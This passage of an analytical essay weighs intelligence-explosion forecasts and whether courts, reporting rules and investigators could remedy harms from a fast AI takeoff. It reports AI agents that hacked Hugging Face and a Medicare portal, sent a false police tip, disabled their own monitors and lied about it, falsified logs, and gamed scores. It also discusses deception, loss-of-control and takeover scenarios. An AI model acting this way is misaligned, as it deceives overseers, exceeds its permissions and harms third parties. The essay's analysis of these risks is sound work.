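| Lifland | Superintelligence within 1 year of an automated coder | Coding fully automated | 30% | December 2025 |
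| Clark | AI able to build its successor without people by the end of 2028 | None stated | 60% or more | May 2026 |
| AI Futures Project forecasters | AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 | No deliberate slowdown | 35% to 65% | November 2026 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year | No slowing down | about 33% | November 2026 |
| Erdil | Explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 | None stated | about 20% | November 2026 |
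| Kokotajlo | Same | None stated | over 50% | November 2026 |

The multiplication gives only a rough estimate, because Clark and Forethought had different systems in mind. An AI that can only just build its successor would meet Clark's definition even if it cost too much to run in large numbers. Forethought's 60% would then be too high, because Forethought assumes 900 times as much research labour from the start.

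Takeoff may also be more likely to be fast if automation comes early. If AI research turns out to be easy to automate, automation will probably come early and the takeoff will probably be fast. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 model, 17% of all runs accelerated at least as strongly as its *AI 2027* model had, compared with 35% of the runs in which a superhuman coder arrived in 2027. If the date and speed are linked in this way, the chance of a fast takeoff after early automation is higher than Forethought's 60%. If it were 75%, the product would be 45%. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that the link holds, since a later takeoff would start with many more chips.

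The 36% includes fast takeoffs that follow automation by the end of 2028, even if the takeoff itself comes in 2029, but not those that follow later automation. So it is also not the chance of a fast takeoff by the end of 2028. It falls between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's estimates, but that is weak support for the figure, because their definition required AI to surpass human experts.

### Forecasters' records and interests

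AI forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for machines automating every occupation. The two events are so similar that the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by the wording.

Recent forecasts have more often been too cautious than too bold. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, estimated a 50% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2050. In January 2026 she forecast that year's progress in software engineering. About a month later, her blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) called that forecast much too conservative. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi.

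Kokotajlo has a good record overall. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he wrote a forecast of the years up to 2026 that got much right, though he wrongly expected a rise in AI propaganda. *AI 2027* did less well at first. When the group graded it, events had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, but AI's effect on research speed was only 17% of the prediction. A critic quoted on Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By November, based on METR's findings, the group thought AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large change within a year suggests that nobody can yet measure this effect well.

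Some data also support the sceptics. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam writes that, according to OpenAI's internal records, the length of real research tasks its AI can reliably complete grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* implied.

Several of the forecasters have ties to the companies they write about. Clark co-founded Anthropic, and investors might pay more for a company they believe is close to automating research. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he spoke for himself and called for a slowdown that might be costly for OpenAI. One member of the *AI 2027* team worked for an investment firm that had bought into Anthropic early. Anthropic itself predicted powerful AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%, while giving Anthropic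 some credit for making a prediction at all.

Forecasters' shared viewpoint may matter more than money. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the most alarmed forecasters as a small world. Cotra and Christiano, for example, are married to each other. Even in this group, most people expected the extreme risks to be years away, not months. Many of them changed their forecast dates after reading the same METR report, from which Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence. Their agreement that AI may automate its own research very soon is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to many independent ones.

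## Which outcomes could still be put right, and how much time would there be?

Whether people could remedy a harmful takeoff depends on what survives it. A legal remedy needs a claimant, a defendant, a court or other forum, a way to enforce the decision, and something to restore or pay for. A takeoff could leave all five in place or destroy them all.

### Four kinds of outcome

Suppose an AI agent wipes the accounts of two million bank customers during a takeoff, while people and courts still function. The bank can restore the accounts from a backup. The customers can also sue, since the bank and the developer are easy to find, and if either refuses to pay, officials can seize its assets. The customers might still not recover all their losses if nobody can prove which system did the damage, or if the losses exceed what the defendants own. Governments can prepare for both problems.

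Harm would be harder to put right if a takeoff concentrated power in a company or state that the courts cannot reach. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe how this could happen. Dictators today rely on soldiers, police and officials, who can desert them. A dictator with an army and a bureaucracy of loyal AI systems would rely on hardly anyone. Citizens would have a claim and know whom to blame, but no domestic court could enforce a judgment, and foreign courts could at most seize property abroad. The victims would still be alive, and countries have rebuilt their courts after dictatorships, so people could restore a good deal if the regime fell. But loyal AI systems would make its fall less likely, because regimes often fall when their supporters stop obeying.

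People also could not count on a later, more capable AI to reset the balance of power, since the winners would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than an AI takeover, because AI systems could seize power more easily with help from people who are already powerful.

A company might also become dominant without doing anything illegal, for example by buying up the best sites for power stations or filing patents on an unprecedented scale. The courts would still function and the company would obey them, but its rivals and customers might have no grounds to sue. Competition law would cover some of this conduct, though in the United States a monopoly won by having a better product is generally lawful.

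In a partial loss of control, people can no longer direct some AI systems but still run most institutions. Victims could sue the developer or the operator, though not the AI system, which owns nothing. A court could order the developer to pay. It could also order the developer to shut the system down, but the developer might be unable to obey.

After a permanent loss of control, nobody could bring a legal case that had any effect, even if people survived. In lectures that Wiblin published, Christiano describes an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems with their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks many people might die, but that a takeover would be terrible even if nobody did.

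| Outcome | Claimant | Defendant | Forum | Enforcement | Something to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm while courts function | Yes | Yes, if investigators can trace the cause | Yes | Yes, up to the defendant's assets | Often |
| Power beyond the courts' reach | Yes | Yes | Perhaps abroad | Very little | Yes, if the regime falls |
| Partial loss of control | Yes | Developer or operator | Yes, outside the worst-hit places | Payment, but perhaps not shutdown | Some of it |
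| Permanent loss of control, with survivors | Yes | None who would answer | None | None | Nothing that people could restore themselves |
| Extinction | None | None | None | None | Nothing |

### Degrees of loss of control

In a playbook for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) tried to grade losses of control. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, but could estimate the economic cost of only 12. They then distinguished three degrees of loss of control by the severity of the harm and its persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt.

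- A Deviation does some harm but is easy to contain, as when a coding agent wiped a company's database after being told to change nothing. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion, which is the loss at which a 2011 US government assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national event, adjusted for inflation. Stix and colleagues do not count Deviations as loss of control.
- A Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
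- A Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. The other four scenarios fall here, and all of them end in human extinction.

People may be able to contain some outcomes that they cannot repair. In one Bounded scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, although the AI resists and recovery is slow. Courts would still be working afterwards, but the Bounded group also includes two engineered pandemics and a large war, after which many victims would be dead and some countries might have no working courts. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting a harm to stopping a row of dominoes halfway, which leaves the fallen ones down.

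The scheme has two gaps that matter for remedies. First, Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so their chart can't distinguish an expensive failure that ended in a day from a cheaper one that nobody could stop for a year. Victims of the first failure would mainly need money, but the second would require engineers who can shut a system down. Second, they left out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain, so the scheme has no clear place for a world in which people survive under the rule of AI systems. It also has no clear place for a dictatorship with perfectly obedient AI, since nobody has lost control of the AI.

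They also warn that people can lose control gradually, so that nobody can name the date on which it happened. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post on the blog thezvi, Mowshowitz separates the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, from the moment when AI systems are visibly in charge. Between the two, courts would still operate and people would still have rights on paper. The deadline for a remedy could therefore pass before there was any damage for a court to examine. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland said he was very worried that people might lose control of their future within three to twelve months. Mowshowitz considers it realistic, though unlikely, that humanity will pass the point of no return in 2027.

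*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about defence in Eurasia Review, offers a more practical test. It counts control as lost when the people responsible can't prevent, interrupt or contain an AI system's unauthorised actions within the time the operation allows. Nobody has to prove what the system intended. By this test, people can lose control because the AI gets faster, even if they stay as competent as before.

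### What a delay costs

Three years of progress in four months is nine times the old pace. If people take two months to notice an incident, AI will by then have advanced as much as it used to in eighteen months.

| Delay | Progress at twice the old pace | At three times | At nine times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Two months | 4 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| Four months | 8 months | 1 year | 3 years |

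METR estimates Anthropic's pace in October 2026 at twice the old one, and three times the old pace is the minimum for a fast takeoff if it lasts the full year. Eighteen months of progress multiplies effective compute by about 30 to 60, or roughly half the distance from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Longer delays don't keep adding progress at this rate forever. If progress returned to its old pace after the four months, a one-year delay would amount to three years and eight months of progress, not nine years.

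The lost time is most dangerous if the faulty system is also doing AI research. Ord points out that one misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all the systems that come after it. If a developer finishes a new model every month or two, a fault noticed after two months may already be in one or two successors. The safe response would be to go back to a model from before the fault, but the developer would then lose eighteen months' worth of progress to its rivals.

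At the same speedup, a company two months behind the leader would be behind by as much progress as used to take eighteen months. Ord expects such gaps to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. A court that ordered the leader to stop for two months would be deciding who wins, and governments would press it hard not to issue the order.

According to thezvi, Christiano expects that slowing down in the middle of an explosion would be costly and painful. He thinks companies' security is too weak to keep others from stealing a powerful system while its developer holds it back, and that their risk assessment is probably not mature enough for them to notice when things start to go wrong.

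Some responses don't take months. When the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a test in July 2026, it ended the test and isolated the machines within an hour, and published its account a week later. At nine times the old pace, AI would still have advanced little in that hour, but it would have made about two months of progress in that week. If somebody is watching a system, they may be able to stop it fast enough even in a takeoff, but telling everyone else what went wrong is harder to speed up.

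### Decisions that come too fast for institutions

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technology of 1925 to 2025 arriving in ten years, with political events speeding up to match. In their scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

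In practice, the change would be less even, because people would not speed up along with technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Their tenfold figure is for technology in general, which depends on laboratories and factories as well as software, so that speed-up could come later than a burst of AI progress, or not at all. Courts and legislatures would struggle to keep up with either.

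AI could also speed up investigation and decision-making. An inquiry might take twelve months, nine for reading records and three for hearings and deliberation. If AI did the reading ten times as fast, the inquiry would take just under four months. At three times the old pace, AI would advance about as far in those four months as it used to in a year, so the inquiry would be no more out of date than inquiries are now. At nine times the old pace, AI would make almost three years' worth of progress at the old pace. AI help could therefore compensate for a takeoff near the threshold, but not for a much faster one unless hearings and deliberation also got shorter.

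Investigators would also need access to good AI systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best publicly available models. They consider it an open question whether superintelligent advice would reach everyone or only a few people, such as the leaders of AI companies. If it reached only a few, investigators might have to borrow their tools from the company they were investigating.

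A stronger version of the reply is that people should leave the hard problems to a well-behaved superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems, such as finding new drugs, but not for problems that arise before such a system exists or that can only be addressed early. Treaties take years to negotiate, for example, and officials already in post will make many of the decisions. The United States and China might agree now to share the benefits of superintelligence, because neither knows who will build it first and each would rather have a guaranteed 20% than a 20% chance of everything. Once one country had built it, that country would have no reason to sign.

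This argument is most convincing for concentrated power, because whoever held that power would never agree afterwards to let a court or tribunal hear claims against them. It is weaker for ordinary damage, because a legislature can still set up a compensation fund after an accident.

### Would there be a second try?

People usually learn to build safe technology by making mistakes. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that they could not do so with sufficiently powerful AI. A misaligned system, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend, might be harmless while it is weak, but at some level of ability it could kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct the mistake. Developers would therefore have to get their methods right the first time they build a system that capable. Bostrom made a similar argument in *Superintelligence*,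 where he expected an unfriendly superintelligence to prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences.

Yudkowsky agrees that developers can learn a great deal from weaker systems, but doubts that the lessons will carry over. Developers can train a system only where its failures are survivable, and it must then keep behaving well where they are not. Some problems may not show up in weaker systems. For example, a weak system has no realistic option of killing its programmers and taking their place, so nobody can observe how it would behave if it had one. A system might also learn to look well-behaved in order to deceive the people training it. Yudkowsky guesses that this deception would appear about halfway through the full list of problems, in which case half of them would appear only after it had begun.

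He thinks people could solve the task in a hundred years with unlimited retries. Developers could also deliberately provoke the later problems in a laboratory, but they would have to predict all of them, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still work at the dangerous level.

A fast takeoff makes this harder because there are fewer intermediate systems. Ord notes that larger jumps between releases would remove the chance to learn from the harm such systems do. A developer that releases a model every three months would release twelve during three years of progress at the old pace, but only one or two if the same progress took four months.

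The most common reply is that failures short of extinction will come first and teach people what to do. Shapira debates this with Zack Korman, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, in *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*. Korman expects security failures to give people many chances to learn and to stop dangerous projects. He suggests that if a company lost control of its own system, another company might raise the alarm and the president could order a drone strike on the data centre. Shapira objects that he can't see anyone at the AI companies who has a stop button.

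Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, called the hacking by AI agents in 2026 "early warning shots" from systems that aren't yet very powerful (The Indian Express, *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’*, 2026). In his lectures, Christiano discussed the Hugging Face hack, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. He thought it followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences, in his view, were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

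These warnings count against the claim that dangerous behaviour will stay hidden until it is too late. Some models already cheat to get high scores and, after developers penalise them, learn to cheat more cleverly. That resembles the deception Yudkowsky had in mind, and researchers can study it because it appeared in systems that could not kill everyone. But if his guess about the order in which problems appear is right, an unknown number of later problems are still ahead.

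Warnings also help only if people have time to act on them. Suppose that, at the old pace of AI progress, a warning would come eighteen months before the first system able to kill everyone. At nine times that pace, it would come only two months before, and a two-month investigation would use up all the time. Other developers also have to hear about the incident. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that there is no common international record of near misses, although US agencies published a voluntary definition of such "control incidents" in October 2026.

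Another reply is that an explosion may level off well below unlimited ability. Ord notes that people who discuss explosions sometimes assume they end in something like omniscience. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, would lose a game stacked against it, and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead. An explosion could also stop far short of perfect reasoning, so different explosions might end at different levels.

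A low ceiling on AI ability would help victims. If progress slowed after a four-month burst, courts could spend the following years dealing with the damage, provided that they and the parties had survived. A low ceiling would not refute Yudkowsky's argument, which requires much less than omniscience. His examples of dangerous systems include one that breaks into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. A ceiling would prevent a permanent loss of control only if it were below that sort of ability, and nobody knows where the ceiling is.

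### Is speed the right thing to argue about?

The economist Noah Smith argued on Noahpinion in November 2026 that if an intelligence explosion is possible, it will happen. He thinks halving the pace of AI progress would only delay it, for example from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037. Preventing it would require a complete halt, which he thinks governments could not achieve because every country would fear that another would go ahead. He also expects AI safety research to fall hopelessly behind once an explosion starts.

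His other argument is that ordinary progress leads to much the same result. He points out that nobody calls AI's leap in mathematics since 2023 an explosion. Smith had written in his introduction to Naam's essay in September that the AI of 2040 will look godlike either way. He also doubts that the difference would show clearly in the economy, since technologies such as electricity tend to spread quickly once they are worth adopting, even if they improved smoothly until then.

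Smith is right that a slow takeoff could also end in a permanent loss of control or in a dictatorship with loyal AI systems, and that neither would be easier to undo because it had taken twenty years. Liability rules and reporting duties are also worth having whether or not an explosion happens. But he treats the outcome of an explosion as fixed, so he sees little value in a delay of two to five years. Those years are valuable to anyone who has to prepare a remedy, because a legislature could pass a liability law in that time, investigators could finish several year-long inquiries, and companies could change their systems in response. If three years of progress happened in four months, there would not be time for even one such inquiry.

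## Could anyone establish what happened and how much damage was done?

In 2026 people eventually worked out what several misbehaving AI agents had done, but it usually took months and depended heavily on records that only the developer held. These were also easy cases, because the agents did little harm and the police, regulators and developers were all working normally. In a fast takeoff, investigators would have to go through the same steps with far less time for each.

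### Noticing the harm

On 19 June an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address for public tip-offs. Staff there first saw the email a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

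The news took 92 days to reach the top of the government. OpenAI didn't notice the breach for 54 days, then took another 29 to tell the Australians, and the message took nine more to pass through the bureaucracy. At nine times the old pace, AI would have made more than two years' worth of progress in that time.

Australia's agencies did not detect the intrusion. Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). In the same article, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dates the breach to 18 July, a month later than the documents do.

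The delay was similar in Philadelphia. On 18 July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which was making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, sent the police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police called the delay unacceptable. The tip had gone to spam, so the police had not noticed it and it did not mislead any detectives.

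Both companies found these cases by searching old records, which is slow because misbehaviour is rare. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and dates the earliest incidents it found to April. It eventually searched 481 million transcripts and found four cases in which models had reached the open internet during tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

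Live monitoring is much faster. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company now watches models during tests, which had let it warn the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours (Infobae, *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA*, 2026). Even if AI advanced nine times as fast as before, it would make only as much progress in those 48 hours as it used to make in 18 days.

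### Who has to report it, and when

A developer that notices an incident doesn't necessarily have to tell the people it affected. The main laws require reports to a regulator.

| Rule | Reports go to | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, to a suitable authority such as the police | In force since January 2026 |
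| New York's RAISE Act | The state | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | Duty in force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
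| Australia's planned law | Not settled | Not settled | Government hopes to pass it in early 2027 |
| OpenAI's voluntary framework | The public | 6 or 12 business days; none for complex cases | Published in September 2026 |

The time limits in these laws start only once the developer knows about the incident, so none of them would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach. A 15-day limit would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email.

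California's law probably would not have covered the breach anyway, because it applies to "critical safety incidents", which mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than a billion dollars of property damage. California also exempts the incident reports from its public-records law, so a victim might never see one.

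Some incidents don't clearly fit any of the categories. In spring 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German software wiki and filled it with about 17,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it (Nolan 2026). NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports the company's explanation that the episode was not a security incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU code's deadlines don't clearly apply to it either. According to the British law firm Trowers & Hamlins, OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose even its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

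OpenAI responded to the criticism with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, under which staff can flag incidents for investigation and possible publication. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* lists targets of six business days for simple cases and twelve for cases needing a minor investigation. Complex cases have no timetable, and OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have been one of them, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). This leaves the most important incidents without a deadline.

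An Australian government review recommended compulsory reporting within set time limits and a new crime of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from doing harm, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. A very short limit has a drawback because first reports are often wrong, but regulators could accept a rough report within a day or two and ask for corrections later.

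### Keeping the evidence

Investigators need the logs of what an agent did, the model version it ran on, and the instructions and tools it had. The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, gave outsiders a chance to find out how much of this evidence survives.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. The three, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up. The researchers concluded that about 700 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had joined the attack.

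The records were good but incomplete. Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and none gave the time of each action, so the researchers had to reconstruct the times. About 7% contained entries that the agents had falsified. The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were all small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Only about six weeks after the attack, they could not run the main model behind it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

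Storing old models is cheap. A model with ten trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up ten terabytes, which costs a few hundred dollars a month at ordinary cloud prices. It is harder to keep the tools and test environments used with the model, which are needed because it may behave differently in new ones. During a fast takeoff, a developer might replace all of these within weeks and would have little commercial reason to keep the old ones working.

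The developer doesn't always hold the evidence. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt deleted pages of the German wiki from its edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Philadelphia's police found the false tip in the website's records. Organisations that keep their own logs, out of reach of the agents and the developer, can later check the developer's account of what happened.

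### Reading records that only AI can read

Many of the Hugging Face transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even if each had been only one million tokens, a person reading full-time would have needed more than thirty years to read 1,300 of them. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

The AI agents used in the investigation made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time. They wrote over a thousand pages of analysis, often missed what was important, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigating agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. They still thought that without AI, the investigation would have been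 impossible in the time they had.

An agent can also give a false account of its own work. In early October, two OpenAI agents weakened systems that monitor them while doing routine coding jobs. One then falsely told its user that it had not removed its monitor. OpenAI thinks this might just be excessive persistence, but has no "satisfying explanation", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* adds that OpenAI had seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, so live monitoring has gaps too. California's law can cover such deception even if no one is injured, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

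People could check that denial against the code, but they would have a harder time checking a false summary of a million transcripts. Investigators can have models from different developers read the same records, then look closely at the points where the models disagree. Better AI would also make fewer mistakes, so a takeoff might help with this step. But if the faulty system is much more capable than any AI the investigators trust, the trusted models may not recognise what it has hidden.

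### Tracing the system and its developer

Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible, according to Trowers & Hamlins. It found out because the agents belonged to a company that still existed and eventually admitted responsibility. If an attack used a modified open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, there might be no developer with logs of what the model did.

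Agents can also obscure their origin. Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that an agent created fake online identities during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The Philadelphia tip read like a message from an ordinary witness, and the police had no reason to suspect a machine. If many developers' agents were working online at once, and changing every few weeks, a victim might not know which company to ask.

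Knowing which model was involved does not always establish who was at fault. Anthropic's models reached the internet during tests because of a misunderstanding with an outside company that ran the tests. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local firm is probably liable, but the law on the American developer's share of liability is unsettled.

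### Proving what caused the harm

A court usually asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers and a patient dies that night, the family may be able to use the logs to prove that the agent caused the shutdown, but they must still show that the patient would probably have lived if the computers had been working.

If the law also requires proof that the developer was careless, the family has to show why the agent acted as it did and what the developer should have done. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, METR thinks independent researchers investigating this must be able to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally they would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed.

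Wijk and colleagues had only some of this access. OpenAI's terms excluded from their investigation how the behaviour arose in training and how far the agents had compromised Hugging Face's systems. They asked for much more data than OpenAI first offered and received it, which is encouraging. But they were there by invitation, so they could not have insisted on answers.

Some legal rules make up for missing evidence. For products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026, a court can presume a defect if the maker fails to hand over relevant evidence. This gives developers a reason to keep their logs, and gives claimants a chance of winning even if the model no longer exists. The rule does little to help engineers find the real cause, which they may need within days in a fast takeoff so that they can fix the next model.

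### Counting the victims

Tran sorts AI harms by their complexity and by how long people have to respond. In the simplest cases, investigators can identify the victims and measure their losses, while in the hardest, damage spreads slowly through whole societies.

Even in simple cases, it takes time to work out who was affected. iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* describes how analysts checked a spreadsheet row by row to find up to 3,000 people after a contractor for the New South Wales government uploaded it to ChatGPT. The Department of Home Affairs' *MediSecure Cyber Security Incident* covers a much larger breach in 2024, which exposed the data of about 12.9 million people. MediSecure, an Australian prescription company, entered administration within three weeks and said it could not identify each person affected. No AI agent caused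 either breach, but investigators would face the same task if one stole or corrupted records.

Sometimes people can establish the number of victims without knowing who they were. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, the official death toll stood at 64 until researchers at George Washington University compared deaths over the following months with the number expected and estimated 2,975 excess deaths. Nobody could say for certain which of the people who died would otherwise have lived, so the estimate was useful for policy but would not prove to a court that the hurricane had killed a particular family's relative.

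The method also needs a stable baseline. If an AI system disrupted hospitals while other systems were transforming medicine, work and transport, researchers would struggle to estimate how many people would have died without the disruption. A fast takeoff could therefore make the victims harder to count, even with excellent AI help.

### Putting a price on the damage

Repairs, lost sales and destroyed property have market prices. The government's losses from the Medicare breach were probably mostly staff time and the work of moving the data, since the agent took no personal information. An insurer or court could add up such costs from invoices and wage records.

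Governments put different monetary values on preventing a death. The value of a statistical life measures how much people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, and economists often infer it from the extra wages that dangerous jobs command. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death, which is the value the US Department of Transportation used for 2024. Britain's equivalent is between £2 million and £3 million, so the estimated cost of the same deaths would be several times higher using the American value.

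Officials use these values to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost, but courts don't award them when somebody dies. Courts typically estimate what the survivors lost, such as the dead person's earnings and support, which can be much less. An assessment for compensation and one for safety policy could therefore give very different totals for the same accident.

Some losses have no price even when someone is there to claim them. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, discussed an AI assistant that had removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list to get its user a place, and could not undo the removal. The stranger lost a little time and a fair chance at a place. People living under a dictatorship backed by loyal AI systems would lose their political rights, and an assessor would have no market or wage records to use in valuing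 those rights.

The official method also stops making sense for the largest disasters. A million deaths at $13.7 million each come to $13.7 trillion, nearly half of annual US output. Eight billion deaths come to about $110 quadrillion, roughly a thousand times the world's annual output. What people will pay for slightly safer roads is very weak evidence of what they would give up to avoid extinction. The total also leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born.

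## Could courts or compensation funds make the victims whole?

In law, making a victim whole means paying them enough to put them back where they were before the harm. Money can't do this for the dead, but it can support their families. After an AI disaster of moderate size, courts could probably get compensation to many victims, though it would take years. If a disaster killed a million people, no developer could pay, and compensation would depend on whether a government still had money and was willing to spend it on the victims.

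Suppose an AI agent wrecks the control systems of a regional power grid in January, and 10,000 people die of cold before engineers restore power. Investigators trace the agent to its developer, and one victim's family sues.

### Negligence, defective products and strict liability

The family would bring a tort claim, which covers most civil wrongs other than broken contracts. If they argued negligence, they would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and caused the death by breaching it, meaning that it was less careful than a reasonable company would have been. Breach is hard to prove when nobody fully understands the system. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that this standard requires only well-established safety practices, and that nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe. A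 developer that ran all the customary tests could therefore win the case.

An AI developer could also argue that nobody could have foreseen the accident. That defence worked for former executives of Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. In 2022 a court ordered four of them to pay ¥13 trillion for failing to prevent the meltdowns of March 2011. The Tokyo High Court overturned the ruling in 2025, finding that the executives could not reasonably have predicted so large a tsunami, according to *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*. AI developers would have more trouble with this argument, since several of them have publicly warned that systems like theirs could cause a catastrophe.

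In a product liability claim, the family might argue that the model was defective because it was less safe than people could reasonably expect, or because the developer could have chosen a safer design. The EU's new product liability rules expressly cover software, but American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Even where it counts as one, a defect may be hard to prove, because a large model has no broken part that an engineer can point to, and nobody may have built the safer design.

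Strict liability removes the question of fault. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives, where whoever sets off the charge pays for the damage however careful they were. Weil wants the law to treat training and deploying advanced AI the same way. The family would then only have to prove that the system caused the death. In Filan's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, he explains that a judge would decide whether the activity qualified as abnormally dangerous, and a jury would then settle the facts.

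Strict liability would suit a takeoff better than negligence, because courts would not have to decide what reasonable care meant when the customary safety tests were a few weeks old. Critics fear it would slow innovation. Weil answers that it would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, which is true if juries estimate the harm roughly correctly.

### Users, thieves and governments

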